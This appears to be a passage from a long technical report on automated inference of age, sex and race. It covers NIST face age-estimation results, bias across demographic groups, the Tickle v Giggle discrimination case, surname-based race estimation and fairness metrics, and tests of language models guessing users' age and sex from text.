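In 2014 the best algorithm NIST tested came within five years of the true age 67% of the time. By August 2025 the lowest mean absolute error on the same visa photographs was 2.58 years, from Regula, compared with 4.27 for the 2014 leader. The improvement is less consistent than those averages suggest, since Hanaoka and colleagues found in their August 2025 update that no new algorithm was more accurate than the 2014 leader on more than 67% of the photographs.

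The first Challenge 25 results, from May 2024, cover six algorithms. Incode's had the lowest false acceptance rate among 17-year-olds, at 4.7%. The rates for the others were 10.3% for ROC, 11.0% for Yoti, 13.4% for Dermalog, 19.1% for Unissey and 35.3% for Neurotechnology. All six companies were selling age estimation or related products, so a website that chose one without checking these figures might have let in seven times as many 17-year-olds as it would have with Incode's algorithm.

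Five months later, Idemia had cut the lowest rate to 2.4%, plus or minus 1.1 points, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. Idemia's next version reached 1.9% in the August 2025 update. Dermalog achieved the 1.7%, plus or minus 1.0 points, that Biometric Update reported for May 2026. The ranges overlap so much that the leading algorithm may be no better than the one that led in October 2024.

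Progress among the other developers is clearer. By August 2025, six algorithms from five companies had matched or beaten the best rate from May 2024, which was 4.7%. Dermalog's earlier entry, from January 2025, had passed 15.2% of 17-year-olds, which was worse than its first entry. Some new products were still weak, and one that entered in 2025 passed 52%.

The table gives August 2025 results for eight companies' newest entries at the time. All the results use a challenge age of 25 and immigration office photographs. NIST weighted every year of age equally in the last column.

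| Algorithm | 14-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds stopped | Adults aged 18 to 71 stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 0.1% | 1.9% | 90% | 14% |
| Regula | 0.1% | 2.4% | 88% | 13% |
| Cognitec | 0.3% | 2.7% | 88% | 14% |
| Innovatrics | 0.7% | 4.8% | 83% | 12% |
| Incode | 0.6% | 5.3% | 79% | 10% |
| Yoti | 1.0% | 6.7% | 76% | 9% |
| ROC | 0.4% | 6.8% | 72% | 9% |
| Neurotechnology | 5.8% | 16.9% | 70% | 14% |

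Idemia's software passed far fewer 17-year-olds than Yoti's, but it also stopped more adults. Much of the difference comes from comparing them at the same threshold. Idemia's software passed 1.9% of 17-year-olds and stopped 14% of adults at a challenge age of 25. Yoti's passed the same share of 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 28 and stopped 15% of adults. A service that can choose its own threshold would therefore find these two products much closer than they are in the ranking. Neurotechnology's software was worse than Idemia's at keeping out minors and no better at letting in adults.

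The same results show that a service with a legal age limit of 16 would need a challenge age of 20 with Idemia's software, or 23 with Yoti's, to keep false acceptance among 15-year-olds below 5%. To get below 1%, it would need 23 with Idemia's and 27 with Yoti's. With Yoti's software and a challenge age of 23, at least nine in ten 16-year-olds would have to prove their age another way even though they meet the legal limit, and many of them have no identity document.

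### Sex, birthplace and camera quality

Most algorithms mistake girls for adults more often than they do boys. The next table gives the same software's false acceptance rates for ages 14 to 17 at a challenge age of 25. Its rates aren't directly comparable with those in the previous table because the mix of ages differs.

| Algorithm | Boys, office photo | Girls, office photo | Boys, border webcam | Girls, border webcam |
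|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Regula | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Cognitec | 0.5% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Innovatrics | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Incode | 0.6% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 13.4% |
| Yoti | 0.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% | 19.7% |
| ROC | 1.3% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| Neurotechnology | 15.7% | 12.5% | 14.8% | 10.3% |

Athar and colleagues also found larger errors for women than for men in India, with the biggest differences between ages 15 and 20. They suggest that cosmetics and styling may be responsible. If software tends to overestimate women's ages, it should wrongly reject fewer adult women than adult men. There is some sign of this in the May 2026 results, where Entrust's algorithm had a false rejection rate of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men.

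The webcam pictures come from much the same population as the office photographs, so the two sets differ mainly in image quality. Border officers take the webcam pictures in a hurry. Faces are often turned to one side or too dark, and the eyes are on average only 38 pixels apart, compared with 69 in the visa photographs. Cognitec's software passed ten times as many boys on these pictures as on office photographs, while Idemia's rates stayed low on both. Yoti's passed about one girl in five. NIST had already seen signs in 2014 that poor webcam images led to overestimates, but had no clear explanation.

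Small changes in a person's appearance also affect age estimates. In NIST's phone video of a staff member, estimates were generally higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses and varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned. Four of the first six algorithms made larger errors on people wearing glasses.

Pass rates can differ more by region of birth than by sex. In the August 2025 results, Innovatrics' software passed 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, 1.4% of those born in East Asia, and none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. Yoti's software passed 11%, 12% and 0.6% of the same three groups. ROC's passed 14% of the East African girls and 10% of the East Asian girls, but only 0.3% of girls born in Eastern Europe. Some of these groups are small, so the higher figures have margins of error of three or four percentage points, and a rate of zero means only that no one in the sample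 passed.

NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. It leaves out countries with a lot of immigration from other continents, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, because birthplace is a poor indicator of ancestry there. Its regional figures therefore don't directly measure how the software performs on Black, white or Asian people born in those countries. NIST also decided against sorting people by skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues argue that photographs don't record skin tone reliably, and that software may respond just as much to other features, such as cheekbones or eyebrows.

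### Whether the gaps are closing

Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that differences between demographic groups were falling among the newest algorithms. For example, Innovatrics and Cognitec had both reduced their average errors for East African women. Those are average errors, however, and the August 2025 results on who passes the threshold are mixed.

Neurotechnology's first algorithm passed 84% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa, 76% of those born in East Africa and 6% of those born in Eastern Europe. Its second, submitted nine months later, passed 10%, 12% and 6% of the same groups. But the rate for East Asian boys rose slightly, from 36% to 37%, so they became the group with the highest rate. Between its first and third entries, Yoti cut the rate for girls born in Eastern Europe from 19% to 5%, while the rate for East Asian girls fell only from 14% to 12%.

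Whether the best algorithms are fairer than the older ones depends on how one measures fairness. NIST uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is zero if every group has the same error rate and one if a single group has all the errors. For 17-year-old boys from the six regions, Dermalog's first algorithm had a coefficient of 0.21, with error rates between 4% and 12%. Idemia's second algorithm had a higher coefficient, 0.75, although its error rates were lower and closer together, between zero and 3%.

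Idemia's software has a smaller gap in percentage points but greater relative inequality. For a website trying to keep children out, the percentage points seem more important, since they determine how many extra children from each group get in. The ratio is still useful as a warning, because the absolute gap may become large if the website lowers its threshold or its users have bad cameras. But the ratio is less reliable at very low error rates, where a handful of photographs can change the coefficient a lot.

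### Rankings for different uses

When NIST published its first results in 2024, it said that no single algorithm stood out, and that is still true. In August 2025, Cognitec had the lowest average error across sexes and regions, while Yoti led for ages 13 to 16 with a mean absolute error (MAE) of about two years, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*. The tenth-best company for that age group had an MAE of 3.86 years.

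Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance* reported that a few weeks later Regula came first across regions, second to Idemia in Challenge 25, and third behind two Yoti algorithms for ages 13 to 16. All of these companies could truthfully advertise a first place. Judging from these rankings alone, a service for teenagers would probably want Yoti's software, and an alcohol shop would probably want Idemia's.

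An algorithm's rank can change with the ages of the people tested, even within one scenario. ROC's February 2026 entry had the lowest average error of any algorithm for South Asian women and for both sexes from West Africa. But in the tests of children's online safety, it ranked 15th on false positives for ages 8 to 12 and 25th for ages 17 to 22, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

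The type of photograph can change the ranking of algorithms just as much. An algorithm from Brno University of Technology had a respectable MAE of 2.8 years on mugshots of people aged 18 to 24, but an MAE of 10.5 years on visa photographs of people in the same age range. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that rankings were still shifting with age weighting, demographics, image resolution and the choice of threshold.

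### When the recorded birth date may be wrong

NIST treats the birth dates in government records as correct, which is reasonable for most of its photographs. But such records can be wrong. In Aadhaar, which holds about 1.5 billion identities, people sometimes give a false age to get a pension early or to pass as adults. Athar and colleagues' Aadhaar study cites a government audit that found 57,394 people under 60 receiving old-age pensions. SwinAge is meant to help staff find such cases by comparing a person's face with the age they declared.

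SwinAge's developers also relied on declared ages. They trained it on 1.45 million Aadhaar photographs and tested it on another 283,515, all labelled with the birth date on record. Its MAE of 2.94 years therefore measures how far its estimates are from the recorded ages, some of which are false. If a man of 57 has declared that he is 60, an estimate of 57 counts as a three-year error and an estimate of 60 counts as exactly right.

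A few false records scattered at random would mostly add noise, but a systematic pattern would be worse. If many people in one district added three years to their ages, a model trained on their records could learn that faces like theirs belong to older people, and it would then fail to flag the fraud it was meant to detect. Athar and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for different kinds of birth record. They also suggest comparing several photographs of the same person, whose estimated ages in two photographs taken four years apart should differ by about four years, regardless of the birth date on file.

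At the age limit of 18, SwinAge wrongly classified 5.7% of minors as 18 or older, more than twice the proportion of adults it classified as under 18. At 60, it erred in the other direction, placing many people aged 60 and over below pension age because it underestimated their ages by 2.2 years on average. This was partly because the data included no one over 75.

If a margin is added so that staff check documents whenever the estimate is within six years of 60, the share of older people whom the software places below the limit without a check drops from 21% to 3.6%. But some of the people it previously got wrong now go to a document check, where they may still have trouble if their papers are poor.

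These results don't show which older people the system would wrongly reject or send to manual review. SwinAge's MAE was 2.79 years for men and 3.10 for women, a gap of only 0.3 years. Athar and colleagues say this gap doesn't measure harm. They call for comparing how often each sex faces a wrongful rejection or manual review, but they don't provide that comparison. NIST's figures show why it matters. On office photographs of 14-to-17-year-olds, Cognitec's software also had an MAE gap of 0.3 years between the sexes, but its false acceptance rate was nearly three times as high for girls as for boys.

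Some groups were too small to compare. The Aadhaar test set contained 42 photographs of 26 transgender people, so the study couldn't report an error rate for them. The proposed system limits the damage from its mistakes because staff review each flagged case, the resident can contest it, and enrolment continues in the meantime.

### From archived photographs to people at a check

A website's users differ from the people in these collections and behave differently. An official took or accepted nearly all of NIST's photographs, and the people in them had no reason to try to look older for an age estimation test. NIST doesn't test disguises or makeup, but most 17-year-olds who reach a real check are presumably trying to get in.

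The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body whose members sell these products, argues that NIST's pictures are worse than those in real use and that products are typically more accurate in practice. This may well be true for a cooperative adult with a good phone, since an app can prompt the user to face the camera or find better light, and NIST doesn't test that kind of session. But the argument doesn't apply to someone with a cracked lens in a dark bedroom. NIST's closest match to that situation is its set of border photographs, on which several leading algorithms passed far more minors.

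A service can also learn little from NIST's tests about how often software will return no age. Almost every algorithm returned an age for more than 99% of the photographs. Hanaoka and colleagues point out that neural networks will produce a result from any array of pixels. A product that rejects bad selfies could give fewer wrong answers but frustrate more users, and these results don't show how large either effect would be.

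Australia tried to test complete products before its ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect. The government commissioned the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing company, to run the Age Assurance Technology Trial (2025). The trial covered facial estimation, document checks and other methods, and concluded that age assurance could work in Australia, though no single method would suit every service. That conclusion can hold even if error rates close to an age limit are very high, such as the 53% false rejection rate among 18-year-olds that Rescorla and Cooper cite for Yoti's software.

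None of NIST's six birth regions includes Australia or the Pacific islands, so its results don't include an error rate for First Nations Australians. An Australian service would need to test its software on First Nations Australians, including enough teenagers close to 16 to measure how often it wrongly accepts or rejects them.

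## Inferring sex, race and ethnicity, and checking fairness with inferred groups

Women-only services and fairness audits sometimes use software to guess a person's sex or race. People disagree about the right answer for these attributes, which is mostly not a problem with age.

### Sex from a face

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known test of sex classifiers. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist sorted the faces into the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker. In spring 2017 they ran the portraits through services sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the share of each group whose sex the software got wrong.

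| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Image quality does not seem to explain the whole gap. The African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the European ones, but South Africa's were comparable, and Microsoft's software still misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else from that country.

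The error rates in the *Gender Shades* table make sense only as the share of each group that the software misclassified. The paper defines error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of "female" classifications that were wrong. The table can't be reporting that share. Microsoft's software classified no South African man as a woman, so none of its "female" classifications there were wrong.

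According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a 2019 follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini found that the companies had updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. The 2018 error rates are therefore a poor guide to products on sale now.

Newer general-purpose models usually classify sex correctly. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four models that handle images and sound on two collections of recorded volunteers. In seven of the eight tests, the models labelled between 94% and 99% of faces correctly. The exception was Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, which scored 95% on one collection but 49%, about chance, on the other, so testing it only on the first collection would have missed the problem. Sex was harder to infer from voices. On short audio clips, Google's small Gemma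 3n misclassified 72% of men as women.

Some models are still much more accurate on one sex than the other, and the direction varies. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, tested open models on photographs cropped tightly around the face. One, MMaDA-MixCoT, recognised 92% of men but only 69% of women, while another was 13 percentage points better on women. When the crop included more of the surroundings, the first model's gap almost vanished, presumably because it relied heavily on hair and clothes. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, mention a similar shortcut in which a classifier trained on a popular set of celebrity photographs learns to treat blond hair as a sign of being female.

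Overall accuracy can also hide failures on groups that few auditors check. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found that two commercial services were about 7 and 4 percentage points less accurate at recognising the sex of people with Down syndrome. Some wrong answers had very high confidence, so a rule that ignored low-confidence answers wouldn't have caught them.

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports a much larger drop on AI-generated faces. The classifier DeepFace recognised 69% of "happy" women as female but only 11% of "unhappy" ones. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers could only compare DeepFace's answers with the sex they had requested from the image generator, which may have given some of the "unhappy" women masculine faces.

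### Gender identity and appearance

All these tests compare the software's answer with a correct answer, and for sex there are usually two options. The labels in *Gender Shades* came from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance, so they reflect how others perceived the politicians. None of the three companies documented whether its product was meant to detect biological sex or gender identity.

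*Fairness through Feedback* (2025) argues that gender is a matter of self-identification. If so, a program can't determine it from a face, however many photographs it is trained on. The paper also cites a 2019 study by Scheuerman and colleagues, which found that commercial services did consistently worse on transgender people and couldn't classify non-binary people at all. A program that can only output "male" or "female" will misclassify every non-binary person, even with better images.

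The obvious remedy is to let people correct the label. This works well for a form of address, though the service could have asked people how to address them instead of inferring it. It works less well for a women-only service, which might want a classifier because it worries that men will lie.

### A women-only app

This dispute reached the Australian courts in a case about Giggle for Girls, a social app for women. To join, a user gave a phone number and took a selfie, and software from Kairos checked whether the face looked female. In *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)*, the trial judge, Bromwich (2024), recorded that the software was supposedly 94% accurate. The app's founder, Sall Grover, testified that she had chosen this level because it avoided rejecting women with poor selfies while still rejecting most men.

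Estimating how many members would be men requires knowing the share of applicants who are men, as well as the 94% figure. If 900 of every 1,000 applicants were men and the software was right about 94% of each sex, it would admit 54 men and 94 women, so more than a third of new members would be men. Grover and two helpers also looked through the selfies of people the software had admitted.

Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman whose updated birth certificate records her as female, joined in February 2021. The software accepted her selfie, and Bromwich found no proof that anyone looked at it then. Around September, Grover looked at the selfie, took the face for a man's and blocked the account. When Tickle emailed for help, Grover apologised and offered to look into it. She then checked the selfie, saw "a male person" and blocked Tickle's phone number.

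The software admitted Tickle, and a person then removed her. The software was wrong under Grover's rule, which went by sex at birth, but right according to Tickle's birth certificate. Better software couldn't have resolved this, because the two sides disagreed about the correct label.

In August 2024 Bromwich held that the app had discriminated indirectly. It had required users to look like cisgender women (women whose gender matches the sex registered at their birth), which put transgender women at a disadvantage. He rejected the claim of direct discrimination because the evidence didn't show that Grover knew Tickle was transgender. He awarded Tickle A$10,000.

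Both sides appealed, and Tickle won. In *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*, Perry, Abraham and Kennett (2026) found that excluding Tickle and refusing to let her back in were both direct discrimination. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act includes gender-related appearance in its definition of gender identity, so it was enough that Grover had acted on how Tickle looked, whatever Grover knew about her. The judges raised the award to A$20,000.

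They also rejected Giggle's main defence, that the app was a "special measure" to promote equality between men and women. They read the Act to mean that a special measure for women can be a defence to a complaint of sex discrimination, but not to one of gender identity discrimination.

In September 2026, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, saying there was "no reason to doubt" this reading. Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026), a blog post that opposes the outcome, argues that the appeal judges acknowledged theirs wasn't the most natural reading of the text. It adds that such a refusal sets no binding precedent and that the High Court said nothing about the meaning of "sex". The May judgment still binds lower federal courts.

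Since the software had admitted Tickle, no judge had to rule on a rejection by software. The judges' reasoning would probably count against a service whose software turned away a transgender woman because of her face. The service could argue that the program had no information about her gender identity, but Perry and colleagues held that direct discrimination based on appearance doesn't require such knowledge. Other women-only services may have better defences under the Act's general exemptions, which Giggle hadn't relied on. One of these covers services that, by their nature, can be provided only to one sex.

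### Race and skin tone from a face

Software infers race much less accurately than sex. Atabuzzaman and Thomas tested models on 1,988 photographs from FairFace, a collection in which each face is labelled with one of seven racial groups. The best model matched FairFace's label 69% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. On tightly cropped photographs, MMaDA-MixCoT did not correctly classify any Latino or Southeast Asian faces. Another model labelled 84% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian.

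Annotators assigned FairFace's labels by looking at the photographs, and the people pictured might describe themselves differently. Atabuzzaman and Thomas acknowledge this ambiguity but argue that it can't explain their results. Two models with the same training procedure but different underlying language models assigned the same faces to different groups, one favouring East Asian and the other Indian and white.

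Skin tone is visible, but it is still hard to classify from a photo because shadows and flash change how dark a face looks. *TrueSkin* (2025) found that most large multimodal models chose the correct tone out of six only 40% to 50% of the time and tended to choose lighter ones.

Scoring rules can hide even worse results. Elobaid counted an answer as correct if it was within one step of the true Fitzpatrick type. On one collection, the model Qwen 2.5 Omni labeled 99.8% of faces as type 3 and still scored 50%, because type 3 counts as correct for types 2, 3 and 4. An auditor who used this model to sort users by skin tone would put almost everyone in the same group and find no disparity.

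Specialised software can do better. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for a ten-tone scale and report 90% accuracy, again counting answers one tone off as correct. They used it to audit well-known face collections and found that some tones were badly underrepresented. One-tone errors do little harm in such an audit, because a collection with hardly any dark-skinned people will still show that shortage. They would do more harm when comparing error rates between neighbouring tones.

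### Race from a surname and an address

US law generally forbids lenders to ask about race for loans other than mortgages, but it also forbids racial discrimination. To check for discrimination, regulators and companies have estimated applicants' race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Elliott, Morrison and colleagues (2009) described in *Using the Census Bureau's surname list to improve estimates of race/ethnicity and associated disparities*.

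BISG starts with the racial make-up of everyone in the country who has a given surname, then adjusts it using the person's address. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each race is proportional to

P(race | surname) × P(address area | race).

The second factor is the share of that race's national population that lives in the area. The method assumes that surname and place of residence are independent within each race.

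In an invented example, 60% of people with a certain surname are white, 30% are Black and 10% belong to other groups. One of them lives in an area that is home to 1 in 100,000 of the country's white people, 8 in 100,000 of its Black people and 2 in 100,000 of everyone else.

- White: 0.60 × 1 = 0.60
- Black: 0.30 × 8 = 2.40
- Other: 0.10 × 2 = 0.20

These add up to 3.20, so the probability that the person is Black is 2.40 / 3.20, or 75%. The probability of being white is 19%.

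If the same person moves to an area that is home to 4 in every 100,000 of the country's white people and 2 in every 100,000 of each other group, the three products become 2.40, 0.60 and 0.20. The person is now 75% likely to be white and 19% likely to be Black.

The example shows BISG's best-known weakness. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so the method relies heavily on addresses to tell them apart. It tends to misclassify Black people in mostly white areas as white, and white people in mostly Black areas as Black. It does better with Hispanic and Asian people, whose surnames are often distinctive, although it may misclassify a woman who has taken the surname of a husband from another group. It identifies Native Americans and people of more than one race poorly.

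Using a threshold to assign people to groups makes these errors more consequential. *Fair Lending* (Baines and Courchane, 2014), a study for an association of lenders, found that BISG identified fewer than a quarter of African American borrowers at a probability threshold of 80%. The lenders had an interest in discrediting the method, since regulators were using it against them. In 2013 the car-loan company Ally agreed to pay $98 million after regulators concluded, with the help of BISG, that minority borrowers had paid more for their loans.

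### How guessed groups distort a measured gap

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) explains why audits based on such guesses often exaggerate disparities. Suppose three areas have 1,000 adult users each, each of them either Black or white, and an age check wrongly restricts more adults in the poorer areas, where phone cameras are worse.

| Area | Black users | White users | Adults wrongly restricted |
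|---|---|---|---|
| North | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Centre | 500 | 500 | 6% |
| South | 100 | 900 | 2% |

If race makes no difference within an area, the check wrongly restricts 8.1% of Black adults and 3.9% of white adults, a gap of 4.3 percentage points before rounding. An auditor might know only people's addresses and assign a race only when its probability is at least 80%. That auditor would count everyone in North as Black and everyone in South as white, and leave out Centre. The measured gap would be 8 points, nearly twice the real one, because the threshold keeps only the areas with the most extreme outcomes.

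Chen and colleagues propose counting each person fractionally instead. Someone in North counts as 0.9 of a Black user and 0.1 of a white one. In this example, this method gives exactly the right answer.

But suppose the check also wrongly restricts Black adults 2 points more often than white adults in the same area, perhaps because the face software is less accurate for them, while each area's average stays the same. The true gap rises to 5.4 points, but the weighted method still gives 4.3 because it uses only area averages and can't detect differences within an area. The thresholded method still gives 8.

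Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real mortgage applications. Thresholds usually exaggerated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold chosen, while weighting tended to understate it. Thresholds can also understate the gap. If all three areas had the same average and the only difference were the 2 points between neighbours of different races, the thresholded method would measure 1.6 points, because each labelled group would include some people of the other race.

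Guessing people's groups from their faces can make an age check look fairer than it is. Suppose the software wrongly accepts 2% of 1,000 minors in group A and 12% of 1,000 in group B, and a second classifier guesses their groups from the same selfies. If the second classifier mislabels a random fifth of each group, the measured rates are 4% and 10%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. An auditor who knows the classifier's error rate can correct for this.

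But the two classifiers may well make mistakes on the same people, since a dark or blurred selfie is hard for both. Suppose the first wrongly accepts 120 minors in group B, and the second mislabels 60 of them as group A but labels everyone else correctly. Group A's false acceptance rate then appears to be 7.5%, and group B's 6.4%. Auditors would wrongly conclude that minors in group A needed more protection than those in group B, even though the second classifier had labelled 97% of the minors correctly.

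Later work has mostly tried to make this uncertainty explicit. Kallus, Mao and Zhou, in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, showed that combining outcomes with separate data on race generally determines only a range of possible disparities. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) reported such a range in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. They estimated that the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, which is a large disparity even at the low end.

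Correcting a disparity is harder than measuring one. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) showed in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* that a model trained to treat the inferred groups equally may still treat the real groups unequally. They propose training the model to meet the fairness requirement for every assignment of people to groups that is plausible given the known error rate. This protects the real groups better but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

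An age-check company would probably get more reliable data by asking a random sample of users their sex and ethnicity than by using any of these methods. Some users would decline, and they might differ from those who answered, but a blurred selfie that threw off the age estimate wouldn't also affect the answers.

### Why equal error rates and equal reliability conflict

Even with perfect group labels, evaluators must choose what to equalise. Suppose a service infers age from activity for two groups of 1,000 users. Half of group A and a tenth of group B are minors. In both groups, the software flags 80% of minors and wrongly flags 10% of adults, so the error rates are equal.

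In group A, the classifier flags 400 minors and 50 adults, so 89% of its flags are correct. In group B, it flags 80 minors and 90 adults, so only 47% are correct. A moderator who treated every flag as equally strong evidence would be unfair to adults in group B.

For 89% of flags in group B to be right while the software still catches 80 minors, it could wrongly flag only 10 of the 900 adults there, or 1.1%. Adults in group A would then be nine times as likely to face a wrongful restriction. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved more generally that if base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, two groups can't have the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate and equally reliable flags.

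Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores, before anyone applies a threshold. Calibration requires that, among users in either group with a score of 30%, 30% are minors. Suppose one also wants minors to have the same average score, x, in both groups, and adults to have the same average score, y. Under calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

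0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 in group A, and

0.1x + 0.9y = 0.1 in group B.

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0. Every minor must get a score of 100% and every adult 0%, so the software never makes a mistake.

Both papers followed a dispute about COMPAS, software that some US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. This finding is compatible with the reply from the software's maker that a given score meant about the same risk for either race.

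A service therefore has to decide which inequality to accept, and the choice should depend on what a flag does. If a flag immediately locks adults out, unequal false rejection rates matter a great deal. If it only sends the account to a human moderator, it may be more important that flags are equally likely to be correct for both groups. The conflict is smaller when the groups' base rates are close, so a service should measure them before assuming that it faces a serious tradeoff.

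### A different threshold for each group

A service that wants equal error rates could set a separate threshold for each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to do this with an existing score, without retraining the model. Supporters can point out that a single threshold affects groups differently. Most of the face software that NIST tested passes more girls than boys, so a single challenge age protects girls less.

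The legal objection is that the service would openly treat people differently because of a protected attribute. Giving girls equal protection would usually require a higher challenge age for female faces, so more women than men in their twenties would have to show a document. An Australian woman might well challenge that under the Act that Tickle used.

Other laws suggest that statistical differences between groups wouldn't necessarily be a defence for treating them differently. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. In 2011 the EU's highest court struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data. Neither rule concerns age checks, but both reject the general approach of setting different terms for different groups. The EU's AI Act goes further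 on race and bans systems that categorise individuals by using biometric data, such as a face, to infer their race.

The service may also guess a visitor's group wrongly, which is a practical objection to setting thresholds by group. In the bell-curve example, a challenge age of 25 for group A and 29 for group B reduced false acceptance among 17-and-a-half-year-olds to 0.6% in both. If a classifier puts a fifth of group B into group A, those teenagers face the lower threshold and pass 6.7% of the time. False acceptance across group B then rises to 1.8%, three times the target. Of the 30-and-a-half-year-olds from group A whom the classifier puts into group B, 31% have to prove their age, instead of 3%. Teenagers would also have a reason to try to look like members of the group with the lower threshold.

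Improving the age software avoids most of these objections, because the developer needs group labels only for training and testing. For example, Neurotechnology's second algorithm passed far fewer West African boys than its first, with the same challenge age for everyone.

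## Experiments on language models that infer who the user is

The language model that writes a chatbot's answers can also infer who is asking, so the chatbot can treat users differently without a separate classifier. For example, someone who mentions a maths test and a strict mother may get a gentler answer, even though no classifier labelled them a child. Researchers have tested how accurate these inferences are, and whether models hold an internal estimate of the user's attributes or refuse some people more often than others.

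### Guessing age and sex from text

For *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labelled the writers' age, sex and six other traits by hand. OpenAI's GPT-4 matched 85.5% of the labels the researchers were fairly sure of, including 97.8% of those for sex and 78.3% of those for age. In one example, it inferred that a writer lived in Melbourne from a remark about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there.

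Careful human readers guessed the labels from the comments and forum names, so these scores measure agreement with those readers, and only on people who had revealed enough to be labelled. GPT-4 did worse in simulated chats, where it tried to draw personal details out of bots told not to reveal them. It got the bots' age right 49.6% of the time and their sex 67.9%.

Real chat histories with self-reported traits are a harder test. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age or sex, then used the open model Llama 3.3 70B to infer such traits from the rest. It correctly classified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, often because it treated technical questions as a sign that the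 user was male.

The model had to place each person in one of four age brackets. It correctly placed 69% of people aged 18 to 24 but none of the 59 people aged 45 or over, and 40% of those it put in the youngest bracket were older. Its explanations often treated up-to-date interests as a sign of youth. An age check with the same tendency would wrongly restrict adults, though the study can't show how many, because it included no minors and "under 18" wasn't an option. Overall, the model was only slightly better on age than a conventional machine-learning method. When it settled on the right bracket, it typically needed 70% of a person's history to do so, compared with 5% for sex.

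Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, tested how well minors can be distinguished from adults, as most age rules require. They generated Chinese conversations with minors and adults, and kept 1,665 in which nobody stated their age or stage of life for the final test. The false rejection rates below follow from their reported precision and recall.

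| Method | Minors taken for adults | Adults taken for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese RoBERTa, a small model trained on the task | 36% | 31% |
| Aegis-Guard, a safety model trained on the task | 47% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a single prompt | 12% | 18% |
| The same Gemini model with a fixed procedure | 10% | 6% |

The model must check that each clue is about the person typing, since a parent may be asking about a child's homework. It must also support its conclusion with short quotations from the conversation, and it can compare the case with up to three labelled examples. Without those examples and some other context, it missed 8% of minors, fewer than it did with them, but flagged about 14% of adults as minors. If the evidence was insufficient, the system treated the user as an adult.

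Half the test conversations came from minors. On a service where one user in ten is a minor, about 38% of flagged users would be adults at the same error rates. The system also has to decide when to look for signs of age, and in a separate test it looked in 86% of the cases where it should have.

The conversations about schoolwork got their labels from the level of the textbook or exam, which makes the test less informative about people near the limit, such as an 18-year-old still at school. Some conversations may not contain the answer. Fifty adults read 40 of the test conversations, chosen to include many hard ones. They were right 73% of the time overall and 55% of the time on the five borderline cases, and they split 25 to 25 on two of the 40 conversations.

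### Estimates inside the model

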